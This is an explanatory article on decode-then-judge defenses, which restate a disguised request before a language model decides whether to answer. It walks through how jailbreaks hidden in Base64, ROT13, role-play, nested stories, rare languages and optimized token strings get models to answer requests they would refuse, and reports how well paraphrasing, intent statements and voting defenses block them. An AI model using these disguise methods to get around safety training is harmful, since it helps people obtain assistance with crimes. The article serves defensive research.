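# Decode then judge: defending language models by restating a request before answering it

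## Why a model answers in disguise what it refuses in plain words

A language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) will usually refuse to help with a crime when a user asks openly. It may help with the same crime when the user writes the request in a code, puts it inside a story or translates it into a language that is rare on the web. A decode-then-judge defense first produces a plain-language version of the request, the *restatement*, and only then decides whether to answer. The defense protects the *target model*, which answers users. The *judge*, which makes the decision after the restatement, can be the target model itself, a second model or a classifier (a program that only sorts text into categories).

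### How safety training teaches refusal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, a stage known as pretraining. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and to refuse some of them. The most common method, which *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) calls refusal training, pairs harmful questions with short refusals that begin "I'm sorry" and ordinary questions with helpful answers, then trains the model to reproduce both kinds of answer. After training on only about 800 harmful questions and 2,500 ordinary ones, an 8-billion-parameter model refused most plain harmful requests, meaning those that don't try to hide what they ask, but it did badly against four kinds of disguise.

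A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it learned to refuse. This section is about disguised requests, which are jailbreaks that hide a harmful request behind encoding, translation, role-play, added text or indirect wording. Developers still test for jailbreaks. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on static and multi-turn jailbreaks.

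*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation, mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can follow instructions in forms in which it was never trained to refuse. The paper also describes a separate weakness, competing objectives, in which training to be helpful and to continue text smoothly conflicts with training to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested leading models on 32 harmful requests. In plain words, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. Under the main attack using Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, the rates rose to 34% and 38%.

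GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, stayed at 3%. It mostly could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were unclear, so the low rate does not mean it was safer. GPT-4 was vulnerable because it could read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that a safety mechanism has to be about as capable as the model it guards, since a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

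Those rates describe models that developers replaced long ago, but newer models still fail to refuse some harmful requests that they can read. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models from 2024 in 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large public web archive. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten best-represented languages and 43.9% in the six least-represented ones, which included Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. In those six languages they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests, so they could still tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, points to training as a cause, citing an earlier finding that training on human preferences cut harmful output by about 45% in well-resourced languages but only 20%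 in low-resource ones.

### Missing the harm, or seeing it and answering anyway

When a model answers a disguised request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. These failures look the same from the outside but need different fixes. Restating the request helps more if the relevant knowledge is already somewhere in the model.

At a chosen layer of the network, a model represents each prompt *x* as a long list of numbers, *h(x)*. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length one to get a "harmfulness direction" *v*. The product *h(x)·v* measures how far a prompt lies along that direction. They computed *v* from well-resourced languages only, then scored prompts in the others. In most of these languages, a randomly chosen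 harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in many where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in the well-resourced languages, so fewer of them reached the range associated with refusal.

Deleting or adding the refusal direction changes whether a model refuses, which is evidence that the model uses this direction and not just that researchers can detect it. Deleting it cut refusal in well-resourced languages to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two. Adding it restored refusal in many low-resource settings, though some prompts still got an answer. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) also found that directions taken from languages where a model refuses reasonably well transfer broadly, while those from languages where its safety behavior is very poor do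 not reliably change refusal in any language. Both results suggest restating a request in a language where refusal training was effective.

Disguises other than translation disrupt the process at different points. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, mainly in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A persona-based attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and one that hid the request in program code suppressed both. Once the model began writing its harmful answer, the harmfulness signal was strong under the persona and rewording attacks and returned more weakly under the code attack, but by then the model was committed to answering. A defender can still use this signal, because the draft answer can contain evidence of harm that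 the model did not detect in the prompt.

Wang, Qin and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by sampling. They drew up to 128 answers to each disguised request and counted the attack as a failure if even one answer was safe. Measured this way, attack success fell by an average of 60%. The test is very generous, because a model that refused on 2% of independent tries would pass it more than nine times in ten. The result therefore shows that the model could refuse, but gives little indication of how likely it was to do so.

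### A request in ROT13, step by step

In December 2024, OpenAI published a worked example using o1, a reasoning model, which writes a *reasoning trace* (also called a chain of thought) before its answer. The user's request was in ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The cipher offers no real secrecy, but GPT-4 mostly failed to follow it in 2023, and Wei and colleagues guessed then that a later model might manage it.

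The encoded text asked for a way to pay for a pornographic website that the police could not trace. Unencoded instructions around it told the model to fulfil the request and not to print the decoded message. In the trace that OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reproduces, o1 proceeds as follows:

1. It works out the substitution letter by letter and writes the whole request in English.
2. It identifies what the user wants, which is help in hiding from the police.
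3. It turns to OpenAI's policy. Running such a site might be legal, it notes, but advice on escaping detection would facilitate wrongdoing.
4. It returns to the instructions around the code and concludes that the user encoded the text to get past the policy.
5. It refuses in one sentence, without revealing the decoded text.

The decision depended on one clause, the wish to avoid the police. Without that clause, the restatement would have been a fairly ordinary question about payments. The restatement therefore needs to show the harm, and a mostly accurate one can still miss it.

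o1 had learned to do this through deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model the text of its safety specification, the written rules on what it may and may not help with. OpenAI blamed earlier failures partly on models having to respond at once, with no room to reason. One example chosen by the developer can't establish how often the process works. It does show the ability that worried researchers in 2023, reading ciphers, doing defensive work.

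### Four places to get a plain version

A restatement can come from the reasoning trace. Older designs produce the restatement outside the trace, and most of them don't require retraining the target model.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested paraphrasing, in which a model rewrites the user's message and the target model receives the rewrite instead of the original. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, asked the target model to state the user's essential intention and then answer with that statement in view. They did this in two calls or, to save computation, in one. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) instead trains the model to state the intent, name any category of harm and then refuse,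 all in a single response. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, had the target model draft an answer and another model guess what request could have produced it. The target model then tries to answer the guessed request, and if it refuses, the user gets a refusal.

| Source of the plain version | Text the defense decodes | Judge | Extra model calls |
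|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten input | The user's message | Target model, seeing only the rewrite | One |
| Stated intent | The user's message | Target model, seeing the message and the intent | One; none if a single response does both |
| Draft answer | The target model's own first answer | Target model, responding to the inferred request | Up to two; none if the first answer is a refusal |
| Reasoning trace | The user's message | Target model, applying rules it learned in training | None, but a longer response |

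Three of the four designs decode text the attacker wrote. The fourth, the draft-answer design, decodes text the target model wrote, which an attacker can influence only indirectly.

### How much a defense can block

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of disguised requests that get a harmful answer. The defense success rate is one minus that. Wang, Bai and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer to the disguised request fulfils the original plain one. Grading methods vary widely. Wei and colleagues labeled answers by hand and kept a separate class for unclear replies. Zhang and colleagues mostly searched for stock refusal phrases. In their main tests, Wang, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 10 and counted any score below 10 as a successful defense. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly.

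Whatever the grader, a simple identity separates the work of the decoder from that of the judge:

share blocked = d·r + (1 − d)·u

Here *d* is the share of disguised requests whose restatement shows the harm, *r* is the refusal rate once it shows, and *u* is the refusal rate when it stays hidden. (In the draft-answer design the target model sometimes refuses at the first attempt, before any restatement exists. The formula then covers the requests that got past that attempt.)

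Suppose, purely for illustration, that d = 0.9, r = 0.95 and u = 0.1. The defense then blocks 0.855 + 0.01, or 86.5%. Perfect decoding (d = 1) would raise that to 95%, and a perfect judge (r = 1) would raise it to 91%. Improving the judge by one percentage point adds 0.9 of a point, slightly more than the 0.85 gained from improving decoding by one point. Decoding offers the larger total gain here only because it has more room to improve. The 95% assumes that the judge does as well on the newly decoded requests as on the old ones, which may be optimistic if the hardest disguises also give the vaguest restatements.

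The value of *u* depends partly on what the defense does when its own step goes wrong. A defense that lets the answer through *fails open*, which keeps *u* low. One that refuses *fails closed*, which raises both *u* and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The formula counts only harmful requests, so a system that refused every request would score 100%.

Experiments support separating *d* from *r*. On one set of disguised requests, Zhang and colleagues found that most models could name more than 90% of the hidden intentions, yet without a defense they answered safely only about 30% of the time. With the defense, models that recognized nearly every intention still gave harmful answers at rates from 0.3% (Vicuna-7B) to 19.3% (MPT-30B-Chat). Since *d* was near one for these models, the share blocked is roughly *r*, which therefore ranged from about 81% to over 99%. Vicuna had little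 safety training, so some of its refusals presumably came from the defense's second instruction, which is to follow safety policy.

This assumes that the judge already refuses plain harmful requests. If *r* is no higher than *u*, better decoding adds nothing. With both at 0.1, the defense blocks 10% of disguised requests however well it decodes them. Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may not work on a model that never had safety training. The potential gain is large when the judge reliably refuses plain requests. Aziz and colleagues measured refusal rates of 87.9% in well-resourced languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. If translation into a well-resourced language reveals the harm nine times in ten, and models treat translated requests like native ones, the formula gives about 83.5% blocked, nearly double the undefended rate.

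Some requests cannot be restated more plainly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 two wordings of a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics. Both asked for the same information, but o3 answered the neutral wording in full and refused the one that sounded more malicious. The neutral wording was already in plain English and could have come from a fireworks professional, so an accurate restatement would not have helped the judge decide whether to answer. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5 on whether its output is safe, instead of on whether to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent.

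## Rewriting the request before the model sees it

Paraphrasing is the simplest decode-then-judge defense. A second language model, the paraphraser, follows a short instruction to reword the user's message, and the target model responds to the paraphrase as if the user had written it. The paraphraser isn't instructed to look for harm, so the defense relies on the target model's refusal training to judge the request. Developers can add this step even to a model they can access only through another company's interface.

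### Odd tokens disappear

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some jailbreaks append a short string of tokens to a plain harmful request. A computer search picks these tokens to make refusal less likely. The string looks like gibberish, and small changes to it usually break the attack. A paraphraser writes ordinary prose, so it seldom reproduces the string exactly, but it keeps the request, which is already ordinary prose.

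Jain and colleagues tested this in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (September 2023), with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser and three small open models as targets. They optimized 20-token attack strings against two of the targets, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, without the paraphraser in place. The table gives the attack success rate in each condition.

| Target model | Odd-token string added | Same prompt, paraphrased | Plain request, no attack |
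|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The last two columns nearly match because paraphrasing restored each model to roughly the refusal rate it had before the attack. That was nearly a full defense for Vicuna, but it hardly helped Alpaca, which answered almost every plain harmful request even without the disguise. In the earlier formula, *d* was close to one for all three models, so the result depended on *r*.

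Alpaca ended up 7 points below its no-attack rate. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the paraphraser, which sometimes responded to a harmful request with an apology instead of a paraphrase. This is a useful side effect, because an attacker then has to get past the refusal training of two models. But a builder has to decide what the defense does with the apology. It can refuse the request, which fails closed. It can fall back on the original message, which fails open and loses the benefit. Or it can pass the apology on as if the user had written it, in which case the target model's reply may make no sense.

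The opposite mistake also happened: the paraphraser occasionally answered a harmless instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing also lowers the quality of ordinary answers, by an amount reported in a later section. Partly for that reason, Jain and colleagues thought it most realistic to paraphrase only the messages that a detector flags. Their detector measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. It caught practically every odd-token string, but it also flagged up to about one in ten harmless messages. Paraphrasing those harmless messages would be a much smaller nuisance than blocking them, which would be unacceptable at that rate.

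### Stories come through

A role-play or a persuasive story works through its meaning, which paraphrasing is meant to preserve. If an expert explains a crime in the original story, the expert will still explain it in a good paraphrase. These prompts don't trigger a perplexity detector either, because the text is fluent.

*LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested paraphrasing on Vicuna-7B. Paraphrasing cut the success rate of odd-token strings from 100% to 20%, but it was less effective against two kinds of fluent attack. Prompts that nest one story inside another still succeeded 100% of the time, and the success rate of role-play prompts refined by an automated search fell only from 88% to 70%. Paraphrasing worked better against a third fluent attack, in which an attacking model reworded the request repeatedly until the target complied. Success there fell from 88% to 26%, possibly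 because such prompts depend on a particular wording that happened to work, while a nested story depends on its plot.

Paraphrasing doesn't always remove an attack, even when the attack is a string of odd tokens. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, examined 100 such prompts after Vicuna-13B had paraphrased them. The string had disappeared completely in only 17. In the other 83, the paraphraser had turned the gibberish into a readable extra instruction, most often about the format of the output (25 cases) or about writing it as program code (23). To test whether the paraphraser had simply invented these instructions, Ji and colleagues showed people one response and two paraphrases, and asked which prompt had produced the response. People chose correctly 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The gibberish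 apparently carried some meaning for the model, and a paraphrase can keep part of it, though what remains is usually too weak to prevent a refusal.

### Voting over several rewrites

The same model may produce a revealing paraphrase on one try and a vague one on the next. Ji and colleagues proposed semantic smoothing to average out this variation. The defense makes several rewritten copies of the message and has the target model respond to each. A judging model labels each response as an answer or a refusal, and the user receives one picked at random from the majority group.

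Ji and colleagues used seven kinds of rewrite: correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, swapping in synonyms, translating into French, summarizing, paraphrasing, and reformatting as a structured document. In one version, a small trained network selected which kinds to apply to each message. The table shows the success rates on Vicuna-13B of attacks prepared against the undefended model.

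| Defense | Odd-token strings | Requests reworded by an attacking model | Role-play refined by automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One paraphrase by a second model | 20% | 36% | 50% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% |
| Vote over French translations | 8% | 46% | 48% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% |
| Vote, with rewrites chosen per message | 2% | 20% | 26% |

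Voting over paraphrases worked better than a single paraphrase against odd-token strings but made no real difference on the two fluent attacks. Each rate comes from 50 requests, so 36% and 40% differ by only two requests. The comparison is also imperfect because the target model wrote the paraphrases for the vote and a second model wrote the single one. Changing the kind of rewrite produced larger gains. Summaries did best among the single kinds, presumably because a summary can drop the fictional setting and keep the request. But in one example from Ji and colleagues, the summary of a fraud request kept both the fictional setting and the demand that the answer open with an agreeing phrase.

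Voting over several rewrites makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps against some disguises and hurts against others. Let *p* be the chance that one rewrite of a given message leads to a refusal. If *p* is 0.8, a majority vote over seven independent rewrites leads to a refusal 96.7% of the time. If *p* is 0.4, it does so only 29% of the time, which is worse than using one rewrite. Voting therefore helps only against disguises that a single rewrite defeats more than half the time.

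Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a general condition. With *N* rewrites, the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

p ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N )

For ten rewrites and a 95% target, the condition requires a *p* of at least 0.89. This is stricter than necessary, since an exact binomial count shows that a *p* of about 0.7 is enough when ties count as refusals. With either threshold, the guarantee in the title gives a result for the vote only once *p* is known, and *p* has to come from tests on particular attacks and can differ for a new one.

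### Choosing a rewrite to fit the disguise

General paraphrasing depends on the paraphraser being able to read the message. A more specialized step may work better for encoded text, rare languages and well-known jailbreak templates.

Some encodings, such as Base64 and ROT13, have an exact inverse, so a short program can undo them without a model. A fixed decoder needs very little compute, gives the same output every time and can't follow instructions hidden in the text. It also lets a judge that can't read Base64 check requests to a target model that can, which closes the capability gap that Wei and colleagues warned about in 2023. Many ordinary English words are also valid Base64, so the program should keep a decoded version only if it is readable. ROT13 uses the same letters as English, so the program has to try the shift and compare the two versions. The judge should get both the decoded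 text and the original, because programmers paste encoded data for ordinary reasons and the surrounding instructions may show what the user wants. A fixed decoder handles only known encodings, so it will miss a cipher that the user invents and explains in the message.

Translation suits a target model that understands a language but seldom refuses harmful requests in it. The defense translates the message into a language in which the judge refuses reliably. The target model can then answer the translation, or it can answer the original after the judge has approved the translation. Answering the original keeps translation errors out of the answer, but those errors can still cause the judge to decide wrongly.

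The earlier estimate was based on the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured and on the assumption that nine in ten translations reveal the harm in a request. But even if the judge refuses only about 10% of the requests whose harm a bad translation hides, the defense beats the undefended model once 44% of translations reveal the harm. This suggests that even a mediocre translator would help, though a working defense would still have to be tested.

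Translating a request into another language and back is another way to paraphrase it. A dedicated translation system only translates, so it is less likely than a chat model to answer the request or follow instructions inside it. There is little reason to expect round-trip translation to help much against stories, since translation systems are built to preserve meaning. The closest evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, who tested translation into French without translating back. With this defense, requests reworded by an attacking model succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna-13B, compared with 40% for a vote over paraphrases. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 60% and 48%. Round-trip translation therefore makes most sense as a replacement for a paraphraser that keeps answering requests or following their instructions.

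Published jailbreaks often reuse a template, a fixed text into which the user can insert any question. *RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) is a defense that stores known templates and finds the one most similar to the incoming message. It fills that template with an unrelated question and shows the target model how to split the result into template and question. The target model must then split the user's message the same way and state the question before responding. In a second version, one model extracts the question and another responds to it.

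On Vicuna-7B, attacks succeeded 41% of the time against paraphrasing, 26% against the one-model version and 6% against the two-model version. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 24%, 13% and 1%. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the text and tables of *RePD* disagree in places. For the one-model version on Vicuna-7B, for example, one table gives 26% and another 12%. The order of the methods is more believable. The two-model version plausibly does best because the model that responds works from the extracted question, without the wrapper around it.

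Attacks whose templates were missing from the store succeeded somewhat more often, but still less than 15% of the time. So asking a model to find the core question seems to help even without a matching example, though it works better with one. Wang, Liu and Xiao also report good results on Base64 and on translated requests, where paraphrasing did poorly. But they translated the requests into German, Swedish, French and Chinese, so the result is weak evidence about languages in which models rarely refuse. The method suits a service that keeps receiving the same published templates.

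### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

Later evaluations disagree about paraphrasing, largely because they use different attacks. The most favorable, *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers 49 models, 19 attacks and 9 defenses, and rates paraphrasing and semantic smoothing among the stronger defenses. The most successful attack in the benchmark, with an average success rate of 24%, used random search, and rewriting should do well against strings found that way. *PandaGuard* also counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the maximum harmfulness score of 10, so a rewrite that merely made the answer vaguer would count as a full defense. Defenses could add little on the best closed models of the time, because Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o answered fewer than 3% of the disguised requests even without one.

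In May 2026, Lin and colleagues separated the attack types and again found that semantic smoothing worked better against odd-token attacks than fluent ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, it cut the success rate of odd-token attacks from 19.4% to 2.4%. The success rate of a newer automated attack that combines several fluent strategies fell only from 60% to 46%. Their own variant, which scrambles some characters or words in each copy of the request before rewriting it, lowered the two rates to 1.0% and 38%.

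A result from July 2026 is more worrying because it concerns undisguised requests. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six open models from 2024 paraphrase harmful requests before responding to them. The share of requests accepted rose in five of the six models, including from 7.5% to 31.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 11% to 21% in Gemma-2-9B. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing preserves harmful intent, which would explain why acceptance didn't fall, but not why it rose. A likelier cause is that the paraphrase softened the wording that would have triggered a refusal, which also fits their finding that the same step reduced refusals of harmless requests. Some of the accepted paraphrases may have asked for something milder than the original, so actual harm could have risen less than acceptance did.

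In 2023, paraphrasing returned Vicuna to its ordinary refusal rate, but a separate and stronger model did the rewriting. When a small model rewrites requests for itself, *r* can fall below its refusal rate for undisguised requests, and the defense then makes those requests more likely to succeed.

The most recent test, which also used the newest models, is *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026). It applied semantic smoothing with seven rewrites to six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The 100 prompts were fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. Without any defense, four of the six models refused every prompt. With smoothing, the average attack success rate across all six rose from 13.3% to 16.0%. Nearly all the successes were against Phi-4, whose rate rose from 24% to 32%, and Granite 4.1, whose rate rose from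 56% to 62.5%.

Across the pooled runs, attacks succeeded in 80 of 600 without the defense and 192 of 1,200 with it. This increase could be due to chance, since a standard test that treats the runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.14. The data therefore don't establish that smoothing made these models less safe, but they make a large benefit against such prompts very unlikely. A related method, which hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps, halved Granite's attack success rate to 28% but left Phi-4's at 36%, above its undefended rate. Pratap and colleagues point out that the visible part of a role-play prompt largely determines the missing part, so the model tends to rebuild the attack.

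For current systems, general paraphrasing is therefore a poor choice as a step for all traffic. It is reasonable for messages that a detector has flagged as odd text, provided that a separate model does the rewriting and a refusal by that model ends the exchange. Anyone who adds it should first measure how often the target model complies with paraphrased versions of plain harmful requests, since that rate limits how much paraphrasing can help and can be worse than the rate with no defense.

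## Asking the model to state the user's intent first

Paraphrasing often fails when a request is hidden in a story, because a good paraphrase keeps the story. Another approach is to ask a model to state briefly what the user wants. A good statement leaves out the fictional setting and keeps the request. Intention Analysis, which Zhang and colleagues published in January 2024, was an early defense of this kind, and later papers still compare their methods with it.

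### Two calls to the same model

Intention Analysis needs no training. It calls the target model twice:

1. The defense puts an instruction in front of the user's message. The target model has to identify the essential intention behind the message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. It has to open with a fixed phrase ("The essential intention of the query is"), and it must not answer the request yet.
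2. The defense adds a second instruction to that exchange and calls the model again. Knowing the intention, the model now has to answer the request while keeping strictly to its own safety rules.

The second instruction doesn't list any rules, because Zhang and colleagues found that spelling out the policy added overhead for little benefit. The defense relies instead on what the model learned in safety training. The second call also includes the original message. This helps honest users, because the answer can draw on details that a paraphrase might lose, but it also means that the model reads any attack again when it decides whether to answer.

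Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on five sets of disguised requests: hand-written jailbreaks, role-play prompts that people and a model wrote together, nested stories, odd-token strings, and role-play refined by automated search. Asking the model to state the user's intent first cut the average attack success rate from 72.7% to 3.79% in the five models that were most vulnerable without a defense, and from 13.8% to 0.1% in the other three (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5).

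The grading probably makes these averages look a little better than they should. On four of the five sets, an answer counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list, including single words such as "illegal" and "unethical". A harmful answer with a warning attached would therefore count as safe, and a defense that gets the model to discuss legality makes such warnings more likely. For the hand-written jailbreaks, however, GPT-3.5 graded the answers and agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time. The attack success rate on those jailbreaks fell from 48.4% to 3.4% on Vicuna-7B and from 60.0% to 0.9% on Vicuna-13B, so the defense clearly worked on these models.

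A model can state the user's intent only if it can understand the request. Zhang and colleagues tested encoded requests and harmful questions in ten languages only on GPT-3.5, and the defense again reduced harmful answers. They left out the smaller models, which often gave invalid replies to the foreign-language questions and might not have been able to follow the ciphers.

### The one-call version

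The version that takes less compute uses a single instruction telling the model to identify the user's intention, consider whether it breaks the rules, and then respond. The table compares attack success rates on SAP200, the set of role-play prompts that people and a model wrote together.

| Target model | No defense | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 45.8% | 39.0% | 6.12% |
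| Vicuna-7B | 73.4% | 5.50% | 0.31% |
| Vicuna-13B | 65.4% | 1.13% | 1.12% |

The second call made no difference on Vicuna-13B, but without it the defense hardly worked on ChatGLM-6B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ChatGLM being less powerful. Another likely reason is that the one-call instruction lets the model skip explaining the intention. These models don't write a reasoning trace, so if they skip the explanation, they never restate the request.

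For Vicuna-7B, the gap between 5.50% and 0.31% could come from wording alone, since two other phrasings of the two-call instructions gave 2.94% and 5.13%. Wording doesn't explain the result for ChatGLM, where all three phrasings gave between 5.4% and 6.2%.

### Recognizing the harm and answering anyway

The earlier estimate of *r*, the refusal rate once the restatement shows the harm, ranged from about 81% to over 99% across models, assuming the models had recognized nearly every intention.

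But Zhang and colleagues counted an intention as recognized whenever the reply opened with the fixed phrase. They had found that such replies generally went on to analyze the intention correctly, but one of their examples is an exception. The request was about clearing residents out of a neighborhood by any means to make room for a shopping mall. ChatGLM-6B opened with the fixed phrase, then described the aim as a demolition that kept the residents safe and well. The restatement left out the harm, although the model still refused in the second call. The recognition rate therefore mostly measures whether a model followed the format, and some failures that look like a low *r* may be failures to decode.

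Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences in *r* to how safe each model already was. But a model's behavior without the defense is a poor guide to *r*. DeepSeek-67B answered 82.4% of the SAP200 requests without the defense and 1.6% with it, while ChatGLM-6B went from 45.8% to 6.1%. A builder has to measure *r* with the defense's instructions in place, especially since much of the protection remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intentions with meaningless text.

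### Training a model to state intent

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested Intention Analysis on newer models and against more persistent attackers. They compared it with their own method, Intent-FT, which trains the target model to state the user's intent before it answers. The table gives attack success rates for two of their attacks. In the first, an attacking model repeatedly rewords the request. The second combines a fixed template with a string of tokens adjusted by a search.

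| Target model | Attack | No defense | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeated rewording | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Template and search | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Repeated rewording | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Template and search | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Repeated rewording | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Template and search | 63% | 48% | 0% |

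Intention Analysis did far worse here than in the original tests, partly because the attackers had more tries. The rewording attack tried each request up to 45 times and needed only one success. If each attempt had a 3.8% chance, about the average that Zhang and colleagues measured on their vulnerable models, 45 independent attempts would succeed at least once 82% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the attacking model uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Still, a low success rate for single attempts is weak evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

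In some of the failures, the model did not decode the request. In one example, a user asked for help with hacking on behalf of a novelist. Under Intention Analysis, Qwen kept this cover story in its restatement, describing the intention as exploring hacking for storytelling, and then gave the instructions.

Intent-FT trains the model on examples of identifying the real request behind such stories. Yeo and colleagues started with 100 disguised requests whose plain versions they already had. They gave both versions of each request to a stronger model, which wrote a passage reasoning from the disguised version to the plain one, followed by a safe answer. They then added five times as many harmless requests in the same format (ten times for GPT-4.1-mini) and trained the target model on the mixture. The passages describe what the user wants without labeling it safe or harmful, because a wrong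 label could cause a needless refusal. In use, a tag added to the end of every message cues the model to write the user's intention first.

When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama only on the harmless requests and their intentions, it remained highly vulnerable, while 60 disguised examples were enough for a strong defense. So training a model to state the user's intention gives little protection unless the training also includes disguised requests.

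The comparison in the table somewhat favors Intent-FT. The search attack normally relies on the probability that the model will begin with a compliant phrase. That doesn't work when every response begins with an intention, so Yeo and colleagues had the attack check for refusal phrases instead, which gives the search much less information. On GPT-4.1-mini, they also used the one-call version of Intention Analysis to save money. They didn't test encoded requests, because the cipher attack they considered succeeded less than half the time even without a defense.

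Intent-FT also kept the attack success rate at 0% when an attacker fine-tuned the two open models on 100 harmful examples, compared with 62% and 54% for Intention Analysis. This required adding ten safe examples with stated intentions to the fine-tuning data, so it could help a company that runs a fine-tuning service but not one that publishes its model's weights. Anyone with the weights can leave those examples out. They can also alter the model's internal activations, which still made Intent-FT models answer many harmful requests.

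Yeo and colleagues also separated the decoder from the judge. They resent disguised requests that had succeeded against the untrained models, this time with an intention written by an Intent-FT model. GPT-4.1-mini refused almost all of them, and Llama refused many more than before, but Qwen improved only a little. Yeo and colleagues suggest that Qwen had weaker safety training. Yet none of the 100 plain harmful requests had succeeded against Qwen. It apparently refuses a plain request on its own but often answers when the disguised version is next to it. So *r* depends on what else the judge reads, as well as on which model is judging.

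### Judging the intention by itself

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, keep the attack text away from the judge. Their defense also needs no training and uses the target model throughout:

1. The target model summarizes in one sentence what the user wants. The instruction doesn't mention safety. If the message is longer than 500 tokens, the defense splits it into parts, such as beginning, middle and end, and gets a summary of each.
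2. The defense puts a short, neutral opening such as "Can I" in front of each summary and sends it to the target model as if it were a new request.
3. If any reply contains a refusal phrase, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the target model answers the original message.

Chen and colleagues tested SAID on five open models from 2023 and 2024 against six attacks, using a grading model to score harm from 1 (harmless) to 5. SAID lowered the average score from 4.34 to 1.05 on Vicuna-7B, from 1.55 to 1.03 on Llama-2-7B, and from 4.16 to 1.27 on Guanaco-13B. Intention Analysis did about equally well on the first two models and on Vicuna-13B, but it lowered Guanaco's score only to 2.26. On Guanaco, nested stories were the hardest attack for both defenses, with scores of 3.10 for Intention Analysis and 1.94 for SAID. Splitting the message helped most against these stories, probably because a summary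 of a long text can easily miss one harmful passage.

The opening words have a large effect. With "Can I", Guanaco refused 95.3% of plain harmful requests and still handled 99.0% of harmless ones properly. A longer opening that began "Could you explain" lowered the refusal rate to 39.8%, and one that mentioned a creative writing project lowered it to 20.7%. That last opening in effect disguises the request again. Chen and colleagues tried 16 openings and chose the best for each model ("Teach me how to" for Vicuna-7B), so a builder would have to repeat the search for a new model and probably after each update.

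SAID detects refusals by matching keywords, and its list includes ordinary words such as "cannot" and "unable". A helpful reply that uses one of them will block the user's request. Messages with more summaries are more likely to be wrongly blocked, because any one refusal blocks the whole message. If each probe wrongly refuses 1% of harmless summaries, a message with three summaries is wrongly blocked about 3% of the time.

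If no summary shows the harm, SAID lets the target model answer the original message with no further protection. To save time, Chen and colleagues also skip the check for sentences under 80 characters, reasoning that models judge very short inputs reliably. That seems unwise for a short request in a cipher or a rare language, where models are often unreliable.

### Reading the whole conversation

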